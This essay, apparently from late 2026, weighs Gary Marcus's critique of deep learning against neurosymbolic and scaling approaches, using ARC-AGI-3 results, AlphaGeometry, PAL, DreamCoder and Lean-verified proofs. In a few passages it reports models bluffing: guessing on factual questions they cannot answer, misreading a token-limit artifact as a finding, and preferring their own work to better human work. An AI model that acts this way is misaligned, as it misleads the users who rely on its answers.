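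The proof task looks closest to being met. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The bet requires 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different areas, but only for proofs that rest on results already in computer-checked libraries or within a limited amount of extra reading. Fermat's Last Theorem is much harder than that, so a system that can prove it will probably pass the test if somebody runs it. Marcus's statement from September may already be out of date.

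Marcus still seems more likely than not to win the bet, because "Pulitzer-calibre" and "Nobel-calibre" are very high standards and judges can be strict about "reliably". But winning wouldn't vindicate his critique of deep learning, because most people can't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay either.

### Where the critique stands in late 2026

The claim that neural networks *cannot* reason about unfamiliar things has mostly not held up. Some of the best evidence against it comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC puzzles, which puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and 99% with a special *harness*, the ordinary software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. It beat human performance on 96% of the levels, according to results from the contest's organisers that Marcus quotes. He accepts that this is impressive,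 but he also takes it as support for symbolic methods, because Astra wrote explicit symbolic models of the worlds it was exploring.

The complaint that models work *unreliably* has much more support. Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the October round, six models tried 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

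One of the failures resembles those described in Marcus's 2018 paper. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It counted the missing answers correctly but presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities, when the token limit had caused them. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and had many good examples to copy, but it put too much information in the chart.

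Newer models had improved unevenly by November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

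A score of 82% doesn't mean a model is 82% of the way to replacing a researcher, since the items it missed may be the hardest. The standard is also demanding and comes from one organisation. But the results fit Marcus's expectation that models would do best where a computer can check the answer. They also show that the limits of what models can do are shifting, since Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt.

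The evidence on invented facts is more mixed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something narrower, which is how often a model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In its autumn 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

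These figures cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to. If a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100, a guessing rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and 16 admissions of ignorance, while a rate of 4% means about two wrong answers. A model could get a low rate by refusing to answer anything difficult, but Argon is a strong model that tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index in October.

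The gap between 59% and 4% shows that users of some leading models still can't take a confident answer at face value, but it also suggests that language models don't have to bluff. Developers seem able to train a model to bluff much less, if they are willing to let it say "I don't know" more often.

Marcus's charge that networks learn *inefficiently* has held up best. The networks tested on SCAN needed dozens of examples where a person needs none, and today's models need trillions of tokens before they can learn a new word from one sentence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the first results suggested that they also struggle to learn from experience. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling to win at all at the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic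 difficulty in six months. Much of that improvement came from companies releasing new models, whereas a human player gets better by playing.

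## How do neurosymbolic systems work?

Marcus's remedy for unreliable networks is to combine them with explicit symbols and rules, which engineers can do in many ways. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted these into six types in a 2020 lecture:

1. A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols, as when a language model translates a sentence.
2. A symbolic program calls a network for help, as AlphaGo's tree search did to pick promising moves.
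3. A network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them.
4. Engineers use symbolic rules to produce a network's training data.
5. Engineers translate logical rules into arithmetic that affects how a network learns.
6. A network calls a symbolic reasoner in the middle of its own work.

The first type is so broad that it includes every chatbot. Many systems also fit more than one type. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems, belongs to both the second and the fourth.

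### Adding a point to a triangle

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a school theorem to show how AlphaGeometry works. If two sides of a triangle ABC are equal, AB = AC, then the angles opposite them are equal.

1. A symbolic engine starts from AB = AC and applies its rules of geometry until they produce nothing new. It doesn't reach the theorem.
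2. A language model reads the problem and suggests an extra point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with two more facts. BD equals DC, and B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, because they share AD, so their angles match. Since D lies on BC, the matching angles at B and C are the ones in the theorem.

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine takes only steps that its rules allow, so a useless suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. The hard step is choosing which point to add to the diagram, because there are infinitely many options. On olympiad problems, the system explores up to 512 sets of suggestions in parallel.

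The language model learned to suggest points without seeing any human proofs. The team generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could about each one, and traced every conclusion back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. In one case, the engine concluded that the line HA is perpendicular to BC, but its proof used two more points, D and E. Someone who started with only A, B, C and H would have had to think of adding D and E, so the proof gave the model an example of useful points to add. In three days, 100,000 processors produced 100 million different proofs, 9 million of which had at least one added point.

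The team tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's method (algebra, no neural network) | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points suggested by human-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the trained network. The higher score is close to the level of an average gold medallist, at least on the three quarters of olympiad geometry problems that AlphaGeometry's language can express. The network added 11 problems to the engine's score, while human-written heuristics added four with a similar amount of computation, as Sutton would predict. But the engine's own rules are hand-written, and half of its 14 problems depended on an algebraic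 component that the team designed.

The network may also matter less than it appears to from the table. Later in 2024, Sinha and colleagues got better results from Wu's method, combined it with rules like the engine's, and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop without a neural network.

### Turning a rule into a number

Suppose a network looks at a photograph and gives it 0.9 for "cat" and 0.5 for "animal". The scores don't fit together, but nothing in the network's design connects the two words. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, add the connection during training. They treat each score as a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If *a* is the truth of "this is a cat" and *b* the truth of "this is an animal", the rule "cats are animals" has the truth

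1 − *a* + *ab* = 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Training then adjusts the network to raise both this number and the network's accuracy on labelled pictures. Raising "animal" to 0.95 would bring the rule's truth to 0.955. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes this kind of learning as logical constraints "relaxed into a loss function".

A rule has to hold for every picture, so the method must combine the rule's truth values for individual pictures into a single value. Badreddine and colleagues use a kind of average that gives extra weight to the worst violations. If the rule is 0.55 true of one picture and 0.95 true of another, the ordinary average is 0.75, while theirs is 0.68 in a typical setting.

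One rule can replace a lot of labelling. Given the rule that all cats are animals, images already labelled as cats don't need to be labelled again as animals. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the method outside image recognition, to business processes such as loan applications, where a network supplies the truth value of statements like "this application is approved".

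Lowering "cat" also makes the rule truer. With "cat" at 0.9 and "animal" at 0.5, training pushes "animal" up with a strength of 0.9 and "cat" down with a strength of 0.5. A network that always scored "cat" at 0 would satisfy the rule perfectly, so training still needs labelled cats. The formula also gives "cats are cats" a truth of only 0.75 when "cat" is at 0.5.

The system also uses the rule only during training. The network learns to follow it on the training pictures, but no engine checks whether its answers for new pictures follow it. AlphaGeometry applies exact logic to every problem, so the two systems offer very different guarantees, although both are neurosymbolic.

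### Writing a program and running it

Program-Aided Language models (PAL), which Luyu Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2022, have an even simpler design. The prompt shows a language model a few word problems with short Python programs that solve them. The model then writes a program for a new problem, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it. For Oliver and his kiwis, the program might be:

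```
friday = 44
saturday = 58
sunday = 2 * friday
answer = friday + saturday + sunday
```

The interpreter returns 190. The model has to understand the story, but it doesn't have to add anything up.

PAL, which leaves the arithmetic to a computer program, solved 72% of the school math problems in GSM8K, while the same model solved about 66% when it reasoned in words. When Gao and colleagues replaced the numbers in the problems with very large ones, the model that reasoned in words fell below 25%, while PAL still solved about 61%.

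But the interpreter can't check whether the program fits the story. If the model had written `sunday = 2 * friday - 5` because of the five small kiwis, Python would have returned the wrong answer, 185. PAL removes calculation mistakes but not mistakes in translating the story into code, so it helps more when a model's mistakes are mostly in calculation.

### Searching for the shortest program

In a PAL problem, the solver knows from the question what to calculate, but in an ARC puzzle the solver has to find the rule from only a few examples, usually about three. One approach, called *program synthesis*, is to search through possible programs for one that turns every example input into the right output.

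The trouble is the number of programs. If each step is one of 20 operations, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ programs with 12 steps. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the search by building up a library. It repeats three stages:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try first.
2. It finds pieces of code that recur in the solutions and saves them as new operations.
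3. It trains the network on the solutions and on random programs made from the enlarged library, which the team calls dreams.

Suppose three new operations each combine four old ones. The 12-step program then needs only three steps, and with 23 operations to choose from at each step, there are 12,167 possible programs. DreamCoder learned to sort a list of numbers this way, after creating operations such as finding the *n*th largest number. Using only the original operations, the sorting program would have been 32 calls long, and the team estimated that trying every possibility would have taken over 10⁷² years. People still had to choose the starting operations and supply tasks that ranged from easy to hard.

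Chollet thinks AGI will need something like this. In his view, a neural network recognises resemblances well but needs many examples to learn a new rule exactly. A program can capture a rule from three examples, and a computer can check the program against all three before using it. He wants networks to suggest where to search for such programs, and in 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue the idea. Because he defines intelligence by efficiency, he doesn't think more search is enough. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his contest, says brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence.

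Many programs usually fit the examples, so the solver also needs a way to choose among them. AlexNot (2026), which contains no neural network, favours programs that compress the puzzle. A full-sized ARC grid has 900 cells in up to ten colours, so listing every cell's colour takes about 3,000 bits. A program of ten steps, each chosen from 50 operations, takes about 56 bits. If a program that short reproduces the whole grid, it probably captures the real rule.

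In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe how AlexNot finds such programs. It changes candidate programs at random and keeps the better ones, with help from hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, cost $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much.

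Combining the two gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored about seven points lower, 24.03%, on the contest's private puzzles, but the two scores probably come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference may not reflect the actual gain. Some gain is plausible, because programs and networks tend to solve different puzzles. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

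The 2026 contest soon produced higher scores. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Program synthesis did very well, but language models wrote the programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

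In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis had earlier reported a result of 1.67% after three months' work on a similar idea. Better language models probably explain much of the difference, though Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices. The results support Chollet's belief in searching for programs, and they also support Sutton, because a general network outperformed hand-written detectors.

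### Do hybrids need less data?

Jiayuan Mao's hybrid, which answers questions about pictures, needs only a tenth of the training examples that a pure network does. To answer "Is the rubber object behind the green object?", a network first identifies the objects. A symbolic program then finds the green one, finds the objects behind it, and checks whether any of them is rubber. Mao and colleagues tested this approach on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. CLEVR objects come in eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes, which makes 96 descriptions. With four spatial relations, there are 96 × 4 × 96 = 36,864 questions of the form "Is there a large red rubber ball behind the small green metal cube?" The hybrid has to learn only the 15 properties and four relations, because the program handles the combinations. A pure network can also learn to combine them,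 but only from examples.

The saving is real, but the test suits the method because CLEVR's questions come from small programs made of steps like "find the green objects", so the hybrid started with the right structure. Photographs of a messy kitchen don't come with a ready-made list of properties. Still, Mao built a similar system for a robot that washed dishes and made tea, and Scientific American reports that it easily beat a neural system when the robot encountered unfamiliar objects.

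AlphaGeometry needed no human proofs, but it trained on 100 million synthetic ones. When trained on a fifth of those, it still solved 21 problems.

Neural networks can also learn from very little data. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts untrained on each puzzle, learns from that puzzle alone, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. It contains no symbolic search, but like AlexNot it looks for the shortest description of the examples, so the preference for short descriptions may matter more than the symbols. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, higher than AlexNot and NVARC together.

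### Why hybrids are hard to build

Somebody has to write the rules that a symbolic system reasons with. Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write them for common sense, and it now holds more than 25 million axioms. Given the rules that daughters are children, that parents love their children and that people smile when they see someone they love, Cyc can conclude that seeing your daughter would make you smile. But some people don't love their children, and a parent at a daughter's hospital bed may not smile. Each exception needs another rule, which has its own exceptions. Leslie Kaelbling, quoted in Scientific American, calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", although she thinks symbolic knowledge is powerful where it fits.

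Even in mathematics, formal libraries have gaps. At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem because the library behind its other system lacked much of the necessary geometry. Many geometry questions were impractical even to state using that library, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

Language models might write the rules instead. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat described asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language. The translation impressed the Cyc team until they noticed that it described the date as touching the object. GPT-3's successors write formal proofs that pass a proof checker. But a proof checker can't be used to establish whether a common-sense rule, such as one about daughters, is true, so writing those rules would still be difficult.

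Connecting symbols to camera images is a separate problem, which Badreddine and colleagues call a main challenge for the field. If a network identifies each object correctly 95% of the time and a question involves four objects, the symbolic program starts from correct facts in only about 81% of cases. In the remaining cases, its reasoning is valid but based on an incorrect description of the scene.

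Perception also complicates training. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that symbols are discrete and fit badly into a continuous space. A network learns through small adjustments. If its score for "cat" rises from 0.6 to 0.61, the symbol it passes on is still "cat" and the final answer stays the same, so the training procedure gets no signal about whether the change helped. Logic tensor networks avoid this by using degrees of truth, which means giving up exact logic.

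Another difficulty is that the search grows exponentially with the length of the program. A neural network can shrink the search by proposing a few operations at each step. If it narrows 20 operations to three, the number of possible 12-step programs falls from 4 × 10¹⁵ to about 530,000. But if the right operation is on the shortlist 95% of the time, all 12 will be shortlisted in only 54% of cases. A longer shortlist misses fewer solutions but takes longer to search, and for long enough programs neither a short nor a long shortlist works. Making the programs shorter, as DreamCoder does, seems more promising than pruning alone.

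### Belle and Marcus, Sutton and LeCun

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that large neural models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols and that scaling won't be enough. They call neurosymbolic hybrids "the most promising path" to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly where people need structured knowledge, explanations and trust. Geometry proofs are a good example of such a task. The argument is weaker as a forecast about AGI, because much of people's work has no agreed rules.

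Marcus made the case for symbols in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Symbols make it easy to keep a record of an individual, such as a customer, and update it as things change. He thought most researchers avoided such structures for sociological rather than logical reasons. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed carried light.

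LeCun's claim that neurosymbolic methods are "incompatible" with how networks learn is too strong, but it is awkward to train a network that relies on a symbolic step. Networks usually learn from gradients, which don't pass through such a step. Engineers have found ways around this. AlphaGeometry's language model was trained separately from the search, on proofs the symbolic engine had already produced, and PAL uses a model that has already been trained. Reinforcement learning also works, because it needs only a reward for the final answer.

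Sutton's objection that adding a hand-made symbolic element is "probably a mistake" applies much more to some of these systems than to others. Cyc is a nearly perfect example of what he warned about. AlphaGeometry's engine is also hand-made knowledge, and it works only for geometry. To use the same method in another field, researchers would need a new engine and a new way to generate random problems, and Trinh and colleagues say that building powerful engines takes deep expertise. Python, however, works for problems about kiwis, loans and coloured grids, and better language models make better use of it. Sutton seems to have no more reason to object to Python than to tree search.

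Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the missing piece is a "conductor" that decides when to use each method. According to Scientific American, he thinks AlphaGeometry has one for geometry, and he would count one that worked in any field as AGI. Mao hopes systems will invent their own symbols and algorithms, and so go beyond what people know. DreamCoder did this on a small scale when it built its own library. A larger version would be neurosymbolic and would also meet Sutton's 2019 call for systems that discover things instead of containing what people have discovered.

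## Are today's strongest systems scaled networks or hybrids?

Kautz's broadest type includes every chatbot, so calling the leading AI systems of 2026 neurosymbolic settles very little. It is more useful to ask where the symbols and rules come from. To work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, a model could use symbols in three ways.

- **Hand-built tools.** The model sends the sum to a calculator or a Python interpreter that people wrote, and reads the result. Anyone can take the tool away and leave the network as it was.
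- **Self-written symbols.** The model makes up a notation or a program as it works. It might write "dep = 880, arr = 880 + 95 = 975 → 16:15", counting in minutes after midnight, although nobody told it to.
- **Built-in symbols.** Engineers make the symbolic part a fixed piece of the system, such as a clock module that handles every question about time. AlphaGeometry works this way, since it can't prove anything except through its geometry engine.

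A system can combine these. In PAL, the model writes its own program and needs a hand-built interpreter to run it.

### What each side predicted

If Marcus is right that networks need symbolic help, the best systems should have built-in symbols, or at least depend heavily on hand-built tools. He didn't expect that making networks larger would be enough to remove this need. In a 2022 post that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, the lack of a cognitive model of the world, had gone away.

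Sutton's bitter lesson predicts that other methods will eventually outperform built-in rules about a particular subject. It is compatible with symbols that a system writes for itself, since Sutton wants systems that make their own discoveries. But he separately thinks that language models learn what people would say rather than what would happen, which suggests that they should do badly in a world nobody has written about.

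Supporters of the scaling hypothesis should expect networks to write their own symbols, because Gwern's argument about why a network would learn to add also applies to tracking objects in a game.

If the symbols that systems write for themselves turn out to matter, they will therefore support both Marcus's claim that intelligence needs symbols and his opponents' claim that engineers don't have to build them in.

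### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 hand-designed games, and nobody tells the player the controls or the goal. In cd82, for example, one button rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover these controls and work out that the goal is to copy a picture in the corner by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their runs to see what had gone wrong. In the game cd82, Opus had found out what both buttons did by its sixth move, but it never combined the two facts and scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. In a third game, Opus won the first level in 37 moves with a false theory of what clicking did, then applied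 the same theory to the second level and got stuck.

ARC Prize's name for the commonest failure was "true local effect, false world model". That is very close to Marcus's complaint of 2022.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same bare interface for every company's model, and it lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses it when a session gets long. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many as the typical successful human.

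Marcus took an interest because of Astra's notes. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered plan for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. The note `9−=(39,4)` recorded where to click to operate another mechanism. In a different game it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, where *P* is the player's position and `empty` means the player carried nothing. *P* is a variable in Marcus's sense, and Astra came up with it unprompted.

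ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language, and it seems that no computer ran any of it. ARC Prize describes a place to execute code only for a third harness, PRO-LONG, where Astra wrote a small library for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a file called `maze_solver.py`, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one more to check its predictions against what it saw. Those runs combine symbolic code written by Astra with a hand-built interpreter. The 62.7% and the 99.9% were apparently achieved without an interpreter.

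There is little evidence that the shorthand explains the scores. The visible notes come from the Standard harness, which had the lower score. Astra did far better when it could keep its hidden reasoning and didn't have to fit everything into notes. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, against 35.2% with the Standard harness. The hidden reasoning may well contain the same shorthand, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

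In a contest for small open models, Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 with an entry in which a 27-billion-parameter language model plays each game by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools made the model worse, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the board as a picture. This is limited evidence against hand-built tools, since it comes from one team whose entry still used Python. The second- and third-place entries had the model choose its moves directly, without writing code.

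### Olympiad medals with and without Lean

*Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed logical rules. AlphaProof, which helped Google DeepMind reach its silver-medal score in 2024, had Lean built in. A neural network proposed steps, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and a search algorithm explored the rest. People had to translate the exam problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof then took two or three days to solve some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

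In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported solving five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Both used language models that read the problems and wrote proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. These models scored higher without the symbolic core of earlier systems, which fits the pattern Sutton describes.

The two results are hard to compare, though, because a year of general progress separates them. The companies also disclosed little about how they trained the later models, so a proof checker may have helped in training. The company Harmonic also solved five problems in 2025 with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. Still, the medals show that a model no longer needed Lean to do mathematics at that level.

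Lean then came back because some of the proofs of late 2026 are too long for anyone to read, whereas a grader can read an olympiad proof in a few minutes. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced proofs, within hours of each other, that two classes of computational problem called VP and VNP are different, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* both came with Lean verification. This time Lean is a hand-built tool that a general model uses but can work without. Claude found a new result about the zeta function earlier in the year, and afterwards Anthropic had its own mathematicians examine the work while Claude and another employee wrote the Lean version.

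### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. The real count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

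On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean with no paper to explain it. The division of work matters to this debate because a person, a neural network, a symbolic program and a library of human mathematics all contributed.

Alpöge chose the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself combine two different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he found the right full-scale setting to match. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

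By Alpöge's account, Claude's best idea was a way to imitate repeated roots. An older proof of a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis used polynomials that have the same root many times, as (*x* − 3)⁵ has the root 3 five times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude suggested using a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. The chain would be about as long as the square root of the number of terms in the sum over primes, or about a thousand lifts for a million terms. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, adds that Alpöge admits he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

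Lean checked the result. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement and not a subtly altered one (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). These checks matter because the proof is so long. Volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code. If Claude had got each one right with a probability of 99.999%, the chance of no mistakes would be about one in 3,600. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson notes from experience that nobody has so far had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been withdrawn.

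The certificate covers only the Lean code, so a network can produce a correct Lean proof and still make mistakes in the written proof of the same theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper arguing that the Lean proof of one of OpenAI's October results doesn't match the written proof that came with it.

Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people have built up over years. Mathlib already included the formal statement of the hypothesis, which came from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Claude and Alpöge added roughly eight lines for every line in the library, though they probably needed far fewer.

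The Riemann proof is a hybrid in the sense that it used a hand-built tool, Lean, which was nearly indispensable for getting 819,000 steps right. Nothing in the account suggests that the ideas came from Lean.

### Coding agents

Marcus also counts coding agents as hybrids. In the interview that Antithesis summarises, he says the big AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's Claude Code, while telling the public that scaling alone will work.

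Such an agent works in a loop. The harness gives the model a task, such as fixing a timetable program that goes wrong after midnight. The model outputs a command, perhaps to open a file or run a test. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts it for the next command. The test output might show a 23:30 train with a 95-minute journey arriving at "25:05". The model might then change a line, run the test again and stop when it passes.

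Almost everything in this loop apart from the model is symbolic. The compiler, test and harness all follow explicit rules, and without them the model could not check whether its change had worked. Marcus has a point here. Amodei's list of what matters for AI progress, from raw compute to data quality, does not include compilers.

But people wrote those compilers and tests for human programmers, who would also do much worse without them. Marcus's theory was about what a mind needs internally, and using these tools doesn't make a programmer a different kind of thinker. Coding harnesses also don't contain much knowledge of how to program. Much of what OpenAI describes for its own harness, Codex, is memory. Astra can keep notes when a session becomes longer than the amount of text it can handle at once, and it can search earlier parts of the session.

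Some human knowledge does enter these systems as written instructions. When OpenAI tested Astra on the FrontierCode benchmark, it included a message like the one Codex uses, which told the model to avoid unnecessary complexity, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says it didn't tune the message to the test. The people who built expert systems in the 1980s would have found this kind of expert advice familiar, except that it is in plain English and the network has to work out what it means.

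The network is also fairly easy to swap. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, put Astra into its existing harness on the day of release and said that testing improved immediately. This is a customer endorsement on OpenAI's own page, so it deserves some caution, but the reported improvement is what one would expect if most of the ability is in the model.

### Was Marcus right?

On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often against great hostility. He found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was now building and manipulating such models in some of its most impressive work. He called his comments very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

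His reaction to the Riemann proof was cooler. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result truly amazing but doubts that current AI could have managed it alone. He stresses Alpöge's guidance, and the reliance on Lean and mathlib, for which he sees no equivalent in medicine or business. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose feat of brute force that led to little else. (He also repeats that the written version ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said that this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports.)

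A supporter of Sutton can reply that the bitter lesson predicts all this. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, a general learning method produced Astra's shorthand without anyone writing it by hand, just as self-play produced AlphaZero's openings. And a tool like Python holds no knowledge of mazes or kiwis, so letting a model use it doesn't build in knowledge of the task the way writing 8,000 chess features by hand does.

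The reply works better for Python than for mathlib. If a component counts as general when it has already worked in several unrelated fields, Python passes easily, and Lean probably passes because engineers also use it to verify software. Mathlib, a store of what mathematicians have discovered, does not pass, and Sutton advises researchers to leave such discoveries out of their systems. He might answer that mathlib is more like a textbook than a part of the machine. But language models are trained on textbooks, so by that argument they fit his lesson better than he says they do.

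Deep Blue seems like the wrong comparison for the proof. Its chips could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers letters. Marcus has a stronger point about the method, which needs a checker and so doesn't transfer easily to open-ended work, where the models are still much weaker. His point about Alpöge's guidance is also fair, but it bears on whether AGI has arrived, not on whether networks need symbols.

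Astra partly vindicates Marcus. He said that good reasoning about unfamiliar worlds would involve explicit symbols, at a time when many researchers thought symbols were a dead end, and Astra's notes are full of them. He also said that scaling wouldn't produce them, and the evidence is against him on that unless OpenAI has built something symbolic into Astra that it hasn't described. Astra is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that language models only learn what people would say, because it worked out the rules of worlds it had never seen by acting in them. In Sutton's favor, it retained none of what it had learned afterwards, since its parameters stay fixed.

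### Experiments that would separate the two

The ARC-AGI-3 scores already contain part of a comparison.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | ? |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the Standard harness, switching from GPT-5.5 to Astra added 62 percentage points. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter added another 37. The adapter gave the model better memory but no additional rules. A score for GPT-5.5 with the Provider Adapter would help show whether better memory is useful only to a model that already understands the game. These results don't isolate the effect of scale, because Astra may be larger than GPT-5.5, better trained or differently designed, and OpenAI hasn't released enough information for outsiders to tell.

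A cleaner experiment would have models of increasing size prove the same set of theorems with the same inference compute, once with Lean available throughout and once with Lean used only to mark the final answers. The ratio *R* would again be the failure rate without the tool divided by the failure rate with it. Suppose a small model fails on 80% of the theorems without Lean and 40% with it, so *R* is 2. If a much larger model fails on 20% and 19%, *R* drops to about 1.05 and Lean makes little difference. If the larger model fails on 20% and 5%, *R* rises to 4, and the symbolic tool becomes more useful as networks grow.

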